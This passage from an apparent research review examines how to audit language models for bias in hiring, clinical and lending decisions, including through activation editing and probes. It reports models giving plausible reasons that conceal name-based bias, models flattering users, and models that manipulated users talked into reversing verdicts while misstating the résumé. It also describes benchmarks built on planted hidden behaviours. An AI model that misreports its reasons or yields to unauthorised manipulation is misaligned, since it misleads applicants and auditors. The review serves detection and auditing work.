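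*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) separates the quality of a tool from the skill of its user. It measures how much an explanation improves decisions, both for an ideal user who uses all the information in it and for actual users. Suppose half of a set of lending models use race, and an auditor has to identify which. If an ideal user of a tool's output would be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, the output offers a gain of 30 percentage points. If real auditors improve from 55% to 62% with the tool, they gain only 7 points. Better training for auditors might then help more than a better tool.

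They applied this to two small models, one trained on toxic comments and one not. The three most important SAE features contained nearly all the information an ideal user needed to tell the models apart. But a language model simulating a human user improved by only 2 percentage points when given three features and 4 points when given five.

People can also benefit from an explanation that contains no information about the model. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that an attribution method ranked as important raised their accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap, so the attribution may have added nothing.

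### Why the rankings differ

Gradients did best in *Pando* when the models did not give honest explanations, while tools without internal access did best in *AuditBench*. These results are compatible because *AuditBench* did not test input attribution and set a different task. An attribution score can identify which of ten fields affected a yes-or-no decision, but a tendency to flatter people has no such list of fields to score.

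Some of the difference in results between the benchmarks may also reflect the investigator model's skill. In *Pando*, GPT-5.1 received the tool's output automatically and only had to propose a rule, while in *AuditBench* a less capable model had to decide when to use the tool, interpret the result and plan the next question.

The two benchmarks gave mostly similar results for the tools tested in both. SAEs and the logit lens helped little or not at all on average in either benchmark, which fits the MIB benchmark's finding that SAE features were no better than ordinary activation entries for locating a concept. In both, getting a model to reveal its behaviour in words worked very well if its training had left it able to do so.

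A loan decision is more like *Pando*'s task, because it is a choice between two answers based on named fields. That is a reason to include gradients in an audit, although the impossibility theorem still applies to complete methods such as Integrated Gradients.

### Planted and ordinary behaviour

Planted behaviour differs from what a model learns in ordinary training, often in ways that make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning makes small, easily interpreted changes to a model's representations. A bias learned from millions of texts may be spread across much more of those representations. The rules in *Pando* were also unusually simple, with at most four fields and exact thresholds. A real lending model may give every field a little weight and treat the same debt ratio differently at different incomes.

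Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on such simple models are informative, because a tool that cannot find a simple rule is unlikely to find a complicated one. This argument is persuasive for tools that read the activations directly, but weaker for SAEs trained before the model had the rule, since they might do better on behaviour that was already present when they were trained.

A model also keeps its existing behaviours when a new one is planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that an investigator may report a real problem in the original Llama model and get no credit for it. In a lending audit, such a problem could be the most important finding.

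## Studies of hiring, clinical and credit decisions

In studies of hiring, medical and financial tasks, researchers judge an explanation by whether acting on it changes the model's decisions as expected. If a hiring model uses race, for example, removing the information about race should narrow the gap in interview rates between applicants who differ only in race. Researchers use this test because nobody planted the model's biases and errors, so there is no known rule to compare the explanation with.

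### Résumés in a realistic prompt

Karvonen and Marks ran this test on 111 real résumés from information technology. They gave each résumé names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. When the prompt contained little else, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less in the open models.

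The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same warnings in place, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. Mistral Small 24B's gap, for example, grew from 2 points to 11.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused this, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it from the prompt, so it is still unknown why the gaps favoured these groups.

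The answer format also affected the racial gaps. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "Yes" or "No". The gaps vanished when the models wrote a short justification first, then returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be selective. An employer who tested only one format could easily have missed the problem. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have gaps of different sizes.

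Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in any of the written reasons. The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning on 63 résumés where the decision changed with the name, and again found none. In one pair, the model's stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that skills from government work were transferable. Its reasons for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, included a "lack of modern tech company experience". Each reason is plausible on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

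### Removing race and gender from the activations

All of this evidence came from the models' inputs and outputs. Karvonen and Marks could study GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini only in this way, because the developers do not release the weights. They could also edit the activations of the open models Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B.

Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender from short artificial scenarios and moved each activation to the midpoint between the groups. This affine editing reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. Encouragingly, the directions from artificial scenarios also worked on real résumés. They cite an earlier study by Nguyen and Tan that used distributed alignment search to find a subspace for race in two smaller models. Erasing that subspace removed about half the bias, but the method worked poorly on prompts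 with a different template.

Internal access was most informative in a test without names. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from one with mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Judging from the outputs alone, this could be a response to race, prestige or some other association with the colleges. But editing the models' activations, using a race direction computed without any college names, greatly reduced the gap. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. The paper does not report a comparison with random directions, which would have strengthened the conclusion.

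The edit had side effects. The table gives the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of candidates they accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
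| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias cannot explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. If two groups are the same size and 12 points apart, raising the lower one to match the higher adds only 6 points to the average. Even a second gap of that size, for gender, would bring the total to only about 12. The edit probably made this model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer using it would interview a quarter more people.

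Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict which models would become biased. They used attribution patching on the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits to rank sparse autoencoder features in a fairly early layer. Models with more race and gender features near the top of the ranking seemed to show larger gaps later. Karvonen and Marks consider this inconclusive because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. An attempt to predict which warnings would fail gave inconsistent results.

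### A newer hiring audit from outside

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, audited four newer models using only their outputs. They wrote a baseline résumé for each of 14 jobs, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, producing 210 résumés in all. Because they knew which version was stronger, they could test whether a model responded to qualifications as well as whether it ignored factors that should not matter.

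The form of the question made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of the 14 jobs in which a model's judgement became less favourable after the résumé lost three required qualifications:

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.7% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 35.7% | 92.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14.3% | 100% |

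For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when the qualifications were removed, but it shortlisted the candidate every time. The researchers found that the cutoff at which a model's scores best matched its own verdicts ranged from 53 to 73. An auditor with access to the logits could avoid this mismatch between scores and verdicts by measuring the decision score *m* for the shortlisting question itself, instead of asking for a separate rating.

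The audit found much less effect from names than Karvonen and Marks had. Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes had no significant effect in any model. In a comparison of 400 first names from five ethnic groups, Nemotron had 29 significant differences between groups and the other three models had none. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

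These results are compatible with the earlier gaps because the models are different and the bias had emerged with company descriptions and strict selection, while Roy and colleagues used structured job descriptions. Roy and colleagues also caution that a lack of significant differences does not make a model neutral.

The weights of all four models are public, so researchers could follow up on the Nemotron result by editing the model's activations along a direction for ethnicity. This would help show whether the differences depend on ethnicity or on something else about the names, such as how common they are.

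Roy and colleagues also tested whether people could manipulate the models, for example with a request from a user who had no authority to waive a requirement. In all 93 cases where such an attempt reversed a decision, the model's justification contained a new flaw, such as marking a missing qualification as met. The same happened in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. Comparing reasons with the résumé is therefore a useful check for manipulation. It would not have caught the bias in the Williams and Baker decisions, where both sets of reasons fitted the résumé. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that their check does not establish whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation.

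### Locating a patient's gender and race

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that handle a patient's gender and race in clinical text. They used OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model with strong stereotypes. When asked to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, the model described a female patient 94% of the time, while about 76% of real patients in the United States are female.

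The researchers ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the MLP outputs at the word "Male". They inserted these, one layer at a time, at the name of the disease in the original prompt. Their measure was the share of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" that each patch achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

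If a patch raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98 = 0.5. The scores peaked at layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name.

Inserting the saved activation at its normal size did not change the gender in the generated descriptions. Doubling it made every patient male, while the text stayed fluent. This shows that the layer can control gender, but a doubled activation may be unlike anything the model computes by itself. Ahsan and colleagues got more convincing evidence without amplification. They inserted the activation for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, into a prompt about colon cancer, and the share of female patients rose from 8% to 96%.

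The gender signal also affected pronouns outside medicine. An activation from the word "prostate", multiplied by five, changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nurse and secretary. The signal therefore seems to represent gender in general.

Race was harder to locate than gender. The model made 74% of hepatitis B patients Asian and 69% of sarcoidosis patients Black. Patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 both had an effect, but no single-layer patch changed race as reliably as the layer 18 patch changed gender, even with amplification. Patching 11 neighbouring layers together worked better. The researchers conclude that information about race is more spread out, which is plausible. As in causal tracing, though, a joint patch cannot show which of the layers matter.

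### Assigning a demographic without naming it

Ahsan and colleagues then used patching to measure bias in a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with neutral ones, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. Instead of stating the patient's gender or race, they inserted it into the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The table compares the resulting gaps with those from stating the demographic in words:

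| Comparison | Gap with patching | Gap when stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Black minus white patients | 8.3 points | 4.3 points |

For gender, the simpler method gave practically the same answer as patching. For race, patching gave a gap nearly twice as large as the simpler method did, but the results varied considerably across four wordings of the question, with a spread of 5.8 points. The race patch was also less reliable than the gender patch. When asked to state the patient's race, the model named the intended one in about 78% of cases, compared with 95% for gender.

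The researchers used patching because a model may suppress a bias when a prompt mentions race openly. This reasoning applies better to recent models, which often recognise a fairness test, than to OLMo. In this study, changing the prompt would have revealed both gaps, so access to the model's internals was mainly useful for locating the gender signal.

The depression test also does not show that layer 18's MLP block produces the gender gap in normal use. The researchers patched a different kind of activation at a different token, and they added gender information instead of removing what the model had inferred. To test what happens in normal use, they could have erased gender from the model's activations on the original summaries and checked whether the gap shrank.

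In a final experiment, the model listed possible diagnoses. The average rank of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between male and female patients and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each came from a single medical case, so they may not hold for other cases.

### Hazards that a probe found and the model missed

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used internal methods to look for errors in medical triage and correct them. They gave two models 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Doctors had judged 144 to be hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of these, a sensitivity of 45%, and Steerling-8B detected 51, or 35%.

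A linear probe on Qwen's layer-23 activations did far better, separating hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues treat this as 98%, subtract the 45%, and call the 53-point difference a "knowledge-action gap" between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

The two figures are on different scales because sensitivity counts only the hazards, while AUROC compares hazards with harmless cases. For a yes-or-no answer, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of harmless cases judged correctly). Qwen's specificity was 84%, so its answers had an AUROC of about 0.65. Using AUROC for both, the gap is about 33 points instead of 53, which is still large.

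A probe could also do well by recognising which cases were written for the study, since far more of those were hazardous. A doctor wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of them were hazardous. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of them were hazardous.

A probe that scored written cases as more hazardous than real ones, and distinguished nothing else, would reach an AUROC of 0.83 without using any medical information. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazardous case with a harmless one. The probe would correctly rank the 132 × 188 = 24,816 pairs in which the hazardous case was written and the harmless one was real. It would misrank the 12 × 68 = 816 pairs with the reverse combination and tie on the remaining 11,232. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking.

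Basu and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the two sources together and do not report separate results. The pooled AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe misranked fewer than 700 pairs. Even if all of these were among the 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs within the written set, its AUROC there would be at least 0.92, so recognising the source cannot explain the whole result. For the real messages, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.7, and with 12 hazards any estimate would be uncertain.

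A more serious problem is that the probe worked almost as well at the first layer, where the network has done very little processing, with an AUROC of 0.96. The researchers also averaged the activations over all tokens, so the probe could learn which words, such as "overdose" or "pregnant", tend to occur in hazardous cases. A classifier that only counts words might do equally well. The result shows that the text contains strong clues to the doctors' labels, but not that the model has recognised the danger. Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier, or with probes on copies of the model with random weights, would help to determine whether it has.

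### How the answers were scored

The low sensitivity also depends on how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911", "emergency room" and "call your doctor". The prompt said that a care coordinator had passed on the message, so the model often answered in the third person, with advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The program counted that as a missed hazard.

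Basu and colleagues report that Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73% when they used a refined list of phrases. About 40 of the 79 answers counted as misses had therefore recommended action. The refined list reduces their estimate of the gap from 53 to 25 points, but their main results use the original list.

Keyword scoring can fail in other ways. An answer saying there is no need to go to the emergency room still contains one of the phrases it looks for. Also, 21 of the written hazards concerned privacy, and a good answer to those might not mention doctors or emergencies. Having doctors read a sample of the answers would give a better estimate of how many hazards the model missed.

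### Four attempts to correct the errors

Basu and colleagues tried to correct the misses with four interventions. In Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 labelled concepts built into its computation, they changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each hazard. In Qwen, they raised SAE features associated with hazards. In two other Qwen experiments, they added the difference between the model's average activations on detected and missed hazards, at layer 22 in one and layer 23 in the other. They call the layer 22 experiment activation patching, but it is steering in the sense used here.

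| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
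| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling did no better than changing random ones. The best result for the hazard concepts came from switching them off, which would be unexpected if they helped the model detect hazards. Almost all the concepts were barely active, and their activations hardly differed between detected and missed hazards. The researchers did not train a probe on Steerling, so they have no evidence that it contained the information they were trying to use.

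The SAE result is hard to interpret. The researchers trained the SAE on only 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 features were active on each token, so the SAE was not very sparse, and nearly a quarter of all features were associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The edit may also have been too weak to matter, since even changing random features had no effect on any answer. The researchers could have checked this by looking for an edit through the same SAE that did change the output.

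Steering at high strength was more successful and clearly better than a random direction at strength 5. The researchers ran out of computing time for the random comparison at strength 10. Several features of the design make even this result uncertain:

- They computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so it may work less well on new cases.
- About half of the cases treated as misses were not misses under the refined scoring. The direction may partly have captured the difference between "your doctor" and "the patient's doctor", and some of the corrections may be changes of wording.
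- They do not report how many of the 256 harmless cases became false alarms. Steering that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would correct every miss and lose no detections.

The experiments also did not directly test whether the model uses the information the probe decoded. The steering direction separated detected from missed hazards, and its cosine similarity with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases was only 0.50. Erasing the second direction or steering along it would have tested the model's use of that information directly.

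Basu and colleagues are right that a good probe does not provide a way to correct a model. Their proposal to use the probe as a separate alarm that sends cases to a human is more promising, because the alarm can work even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. A clinic would first need to test the alarm on many more real messages.

### Preferences in financial decisions

A language model's choice between financial options can depend on their order. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that chose between two options. Their employer, Domyn, reported in a post of the same name that the models favoured whichever option came first. The researchers traced the bias mainly to the middle and late layers, where some attention heads appeared repeatedly.

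Roy and colleagues found the opposite preference in their hiring audit. All four models were more likely to choose the stronger of two résumés when it came second, and Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. An order effect found in one model may run in the other direction in another model, and different heads may produce it.

Anyone can detect this bias without examining the model's internals by swapping the order of the options. A simple remedy is to run both orders and send the case to a person if the answers disagree. The internal analysis also identifies attention heads that a developer could try to repair, but a lender that only wants consistent decisions does not need this analysis.

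Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, combined a gradient with an intervention to control a model's general preference for buying or selling shares. They gave five open models equal amounts of positive and negative evidence about 427 companies. A model without a preference should then buy about as often as it sells. Their bias score is

bias = (buy decisions − sell decisions) / (buy decisions + sell decisions)

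The bias runs from −1 for a model that always sells to 1 for one that always buys. To find a neuron that controlled this preference, the researchers calculated the gradient of logit(buy) − logit(sell) for every MLP neuron and averaged it over the companies. They kept the neurons with the largest averages, added different constants to each neuron's activation, and measured the bias. They used half the companies to choose the constant for each target and the other half to check it.

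In Qwen3-8B, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 brought the bias to the target values with a typical error of 0.038. In all five models, changing a single neuron moved the bias steadily in one direction, and in four it moved the bias across nearly the whole range. The gradient narrowed down a very large number of candidates, and the intervention then showed which ones worked.

This success is compatible with the failures in triage, because Park and colleagues shifted a general tendency, while Basu and colleagues needed to change the answer in some cases and preserve it in others. Park and colleagues chose the neuron for its effect when they changed its activation, so the experiment does not show that the neuron normally causes the bias. Replacing its activation with the value from a run with another company would test that better.

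Changing the neuron also changed the written rationales, which emphasised different parts of the same evidence. An investor reading one would see a reasoned case for buying or selling, with no sign that someone had adjusted the model.

### Explanations in credit-risk research

Methods that intervene inside the model are rare in research on credit. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviewed 60 papers from 2020 to 2025, including some on related subjects such as fraud and market sentiment. The most common tools for explaining a trained model were SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for slightly altered versions of an input. Other papers relied on written reasoning or on models designed to be easier to interpret. Causal and counterfactual reasoning was "almost absent". The review covers published research, so it does not show what lenders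 use.

The preference for SHAP is understandable because SHAP needs only a model's outputs and scores each field. But the impossibility theorem applies to it, so its scores may mislead borrowers about what to change. One of the reviewed papers used ChatGPT to turn SHAP and LIME results into readable text, which may make an explanation more convincing but cannot make the scores more faithful.

Some of the reviewed systems also have two stages. A language model reads the borrower's description of the loan and produces a risk indicator, and a conventional model combines that indicator with income and other financial data. If a lender applies SHAP only to the second model, it may learn that the indicator counted against the borrower, but not which words in the description led to it. To find out, the lender has to change the description and run the language model again.

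## A combined audit of a decision-support model

SHAP scores, the usual evidence in credit research, cannot show whether a model treats similar applicants differently because of what it associates with their district. An audit can investigate this with several methods, using each result to decide what to test next.

Suppose a lender uses its model to advise loan officers, who make the final decisions. An auditor with white-box access wants to know whether an applicant's postcode affects the advice and, if so, whether the model uses the racial makeup of the district. All the numbers in this audit are invented.

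### Decisions to make before testing

The auditor first chooses *m* as the decision score, measured at the final colon when the model answers in one word with random sampling switched off. The auditor then draws 400 applications at random from the past year and writes two versions of each, one with a postcode where most residents are white (group A) and one with a postcode where most are Black (group B). The two districts have similar incomes and house prices.

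The prompt also has to stay fixed. Roy and colleagues audit the whole configured system, including the prompt, the screening rules, the answer format and each user's permissions. In their hiring tests, spelling out the permissions and marking off the résumé text in the prompt cut compliance with unauthorised insiders' requests from about 65% to 1%, without any change to the model.

The auditor also writes down in advance which results would count against the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. The auditor might predict that removing information about racial makeup will at least halve the gap between the two versions, while a random edit of the same size will not.

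These choices limit every later claim. A gap in these files would not show how the model treats business loans or what it advises when it reasons in writing first.

### Measuring the gap

In 42 pairs, the model approves the group A version and denies the group B version. In 10 pairs it does the opposite, and in the other 348 the verdict stays the same. If *b* is 42, *c* is 10 and *n* is 400, then

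gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 32/400 = 8 percentage points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(52 − 2.56)/400 ≈ 1.76 percentage points

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is about 4.6 to 11.4 points. The auditor can claim that changing an applicant's postcode from group A to group B lowers the approval rate by about 8 points in applications like these.

In 42 files, the group B postcode alone turned an approval into a denial, so the pairs also support a claim about each of those files. The postcode decided 52 verdicts, or 13% of the total, so the net gap understates how often it matters.

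The reason for the gap is still unknown. Matching the districts makes income and house prices less likely explanations, but the districts may differ in other ways, such as how often their residents default.

### Other fields and hidden information

The auditor next ranks the six fields by gradient, then replaces each field's value with one from another application. Suppose missed payments ranks last by gradient, but replacing its value changes 17% of verdicts. The replacement result should take precedence because it comes from running the model on realistic files.

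With only six fields, the auditor could skip the gradient and replace each field in turn. A gradient ranking is more useful for a long input, such as a 3,000-word medical record, where testing every passage would take hundreds of runs. Even then, the auditor should replace some low-ranked passages to check whether the ranking missed any that affect the decision.

To find out what the model associates with the postcode, the auditor trains a probe for racial makeup on the activations from 4,000 other applications. The probe is right 88% of the time on postcodes it has never seen. Probes trained on shuffled labels reach 52%, and probes trained on copies of the model with random weights reach 70%. In districts where the usual relationship between race and house prices is reversed, the original probe is still right 84% of the time. The auditor can claim that racial makeup is decodable at this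 layer and that training the model made it easier to decode.

Probes can also reveal useful information that the model barely uses. Suppose some files contain a note from the bank saying that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. If a probe detects this in 95% of cases, but adding the note hardly changes *m*, the model encodes the information but gives it little weight. An applicant could be refused a loan for this reason even if the model shows no bias between groups.

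Labels for a probe may be legally sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, extends the permission to process data such as a person's race to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, one condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. Karvonen and Marks computed directions from artificial scenarios, and those directions worked on real résumés, so an auditor in the EU may have to try artificial scenarios first. The district-wide census figures used here raise fewer problems than records of each applicant's race.

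### From attention heads to a direction

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads on its output. The auditor then runs exact patching on the 20 heads with the largest estimates, and on 20 chosen at random from the rest in case the estimates missed an important head.

Suppose a search identifies three heads in layers 14 to 16. Inserting their outputs from the group B run into the group A run produces 65% of the average drop in *m*. This is evidence that these heads can carry much of the postcode's influence in these pairs. It does not show what their outputs represent, or that no other heads could do the same. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model uses racial makeup could skip this search, which mainly helps developers plan repairs.

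The decisive test is to edit activations along the direction that separates the two kinds of district. The auditor computes this direction from the 4,000 other applications and moves activations to the midpoint between the group averages. The auditor chooses which layers to edit using a separate set of 200 pairs, so that the main result is not inflated by selecting the layers that happened to work best.

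For comparison, the auditor also edits a random direction. The two groups have almost the same average along most random directions, so moving activations to the midpoint might hardly change them. The auditor therefore scales the random edit to move each activation as far as the real edit does. The results for the 400 pairs are:

| Version of the model | Gap between groups | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
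| Unedited | 8 points (42 against B, 10 against A) | 4.6 to 11.4 |
| Racial-makeup direction edited | 1 point (14 against B, 10 against A) | −1.4 to 3.4 |
| Random direction edited | 8 points | similar to unedited |

### How to read the drop from 8 points to 1

Every row uses the same files, so the auditor should calculate a paired interval for the reduction itself. The interval's width depends on which files still change verdict after the edit. Even in the least favourable case, the interval for the 7-point reduction would be about 1.8 to 12.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

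The random edit makes general disruption an unlikely explanation too, though several random directions would be a better control than one. The auditor can claim that, in applications like these, most of the postcode gap depends on information that the targeted edit removes.

This information could be racial makeup or something closely tied to it. To distinguish the two, the auditor can edit the directions for house prices and default rates. If either edit also closes the gap, the auditor cannot tell which property matters, but if neither does, racial makeup becomes a much better explanation.

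The edited model may still have a gap. At the upper end of the interval, 3.4 points, it would deny 340 more of 10,000 group B applicants than if the same applicants had group A postcodes. Narrowing the interval to 1 point on either side would take about 2,300 pairs if verdicts keep changing at the same rate.

Twenty-four verdicts also still depend on the postcode, so a lender could truthfully report a small average gap and still owe some applicants an explanation. The experiment does not show whether the model uses the same information in other decisions, or where it learned the pattern, which would require its training data.

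### Side effects, new files and updates

Before the edit, the model approved 61% of the group A versions and 53% of the group B versions. Afterwards, it approved 59% and 58%. The overall rate rose only from 57% to 58.5%, so the edit did not simply make the model more lenient towards everyone.

The auditor should also check that the edited model still gives valid answers, still ranks repaid loans above defaulted ones, and has not developed a gap between men and women. If the AUROC for telling repaid from defaulted loans falls from 0.74 to 0.73, the auditor can report a small loss on this test but cannot claim that the edit is harmless in every use of the model.

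A lender that wants to use the edit as a remedy should compare it with a simpler one. In the checklist in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to show that an intervention works better than standard methods such as prompting and leaves other abilities intact. The obvious alternative here is to delete the postcode from the file. If this closes the gap without making the advice worse, the lender does not need to edit activations. Deletion may fail if an employer's address or a branch name also reveals the district.

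The auditor then repeats the tests on new files, such as applications from other branches, without changing the direction, the layers or the scoring method. A similar result would extend the claim to those branches. If the gap closes only on the original files, the direction may have captured something specific to those files.

An update to the model requires another audit. The Alan Turing Institute's *Causal Mediation Analysis in Language Models* warns that causal relationships found in one version of a model may not hold in another. Rerunning the 400 pairs is a sensible first check because it takes only 800 runs. But even if the gap is still 8 points, the new version may produce it differently, so the earlier explanation needs testing again.

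The AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification" is too narrow to determine when a new audit is needed. It covers only changes that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. A planned update or a new sentence in the prompt could change the gap without meeting this definition.

### The strongest claim from each method

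The table gives the most that each method can support if the auditor has run suitable controls.

| Method | Question | Access needed | Main false positive | Main false negative | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | Does changing this field change the verdict? | Outputs | The change makes the file unrealistic or alters something else | Another field carries the same information | "Changing the postcode lowers approval by 8 points in these files" |
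| Input gradients | Which fields is *m* sensitive to? | Weights | A tiny change matters but no realistic one does | The score is flat at the field's present value | "Small changes to this field change *m*" |
| Integrated Gradients | How does the difference from a baseline file divide among the fields? | Weights | Readers take a share of the difference for the effect of a small change | Positive and negative scores cancel within a field | "This is the field's share relative to this baseline" |
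| Training-data attribution | Which texts make this answer more likely? | Weights and training data | A text ranks highly because of its format | Many texts teach the same thing | "Removing these texts and retraining reduced the gap" |
| Probe | Can a classifier read this property? | Activations | The probe reads a correlated property or memorises | The information is in another layer or form | "Racial makeup is decodable here" |
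| Attribution patching | Which components should the auditor patch? | Activations and gradients | Curvature inflates an estimate | A head's attention is saturated | "These components are good candidates" |
| Activation patching | Does replacing this state change *m*? | Ability to replace activations | The patch creates a state that never occurs naturally | Backup components compensate | "This state can carry 65% of the effect in these pairs" |
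| Editing a direction | Does the gap depend on this information? | Ability to edit activations | The edit removes a correlated property | The information survives elsewhere | "Most of the gap depends on what the edit removed" |
| Replacing written reasoning | Does the effect pass through the text? | Outputs and the ability to supply reasoning | The model copies a verdict from the text | The model restores the missing reason later | "Replacing the reasoning changes the approval rate by this much" |

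Results from different rows can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone. The pairs establish a gap, the probe shows that information about racial makeup is available, and the edit links that information to the gap. Adding more results from the same row helps less because they can share the same error. For example, five probes could give matching results about race when all of them are detecting house prices.

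### Records that others can check

An outside expert should be able to tell which conclusions would fail if one piece of evidence were wrong. For example, if the census labels for the probe were ten years out of date, the 8-point gap would stand because it depends only on the verdicts, but the description of the two groups would need checking. The claim that the model uses racial makeup would be in doubt until someone repeated the probe and the edit.

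Lan and colleagues propose a system of this kind for interpretability research in general. It would track the assumptions, experiments and earlier claims behind each conclusion. They also want a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms that do not fit into papers. Researchers could revise their assessments there at any time, and useful practices from the platform would gradually become guidelines for professional auditors.

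Their preliminary guidelines include testing a method on random models or scrambled labels, reporting unfavourable cases, and following a probe with a causal intervention. They also recommend checking how often a sparse autoencoder feature misses examples of its supposed concept. One reason is "absorption". For example, a feature for poor districts might fail to activate on postcode 4170 because a more specific feature for that postcode activates instead.

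MIAME, which sets the minimum information that researchers must report about certain genetic experiments, is a precedent from biology. Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they do not want their guidelines adopted before people have tested them in practice. Their platform is still a proposal and would depend on researchers volunteering to check one another's work.

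Lenders could not publish real applications, but they could publish the code, the invented test files and the full list of comparisons they ran. The list matters because one successful edit is much weaker evidence if the auditor tried 50 edits and reported only the best.

### What an auditor can do with only an API

Many organisations use a model through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns an answer. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need weights and activations, which the developers of many leading models do not share. An auditor with only API access can still measure the gap, replace fields, compare prompts and look for contradictions between the file and the written reasons.

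If the API returns the probabilities of the two answers, the auditor can even calculate *m* exactly:

*m* = ln P(Approve) − ln P(Deny)

This works because softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits when it turns them into log-probabilities. If the API returns only text, the auditor can estimate *m* by asking repeatedly, as long as the service samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. Forty approvals in 100 one-word answers give ln(40/60) ≈ −0.4, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.

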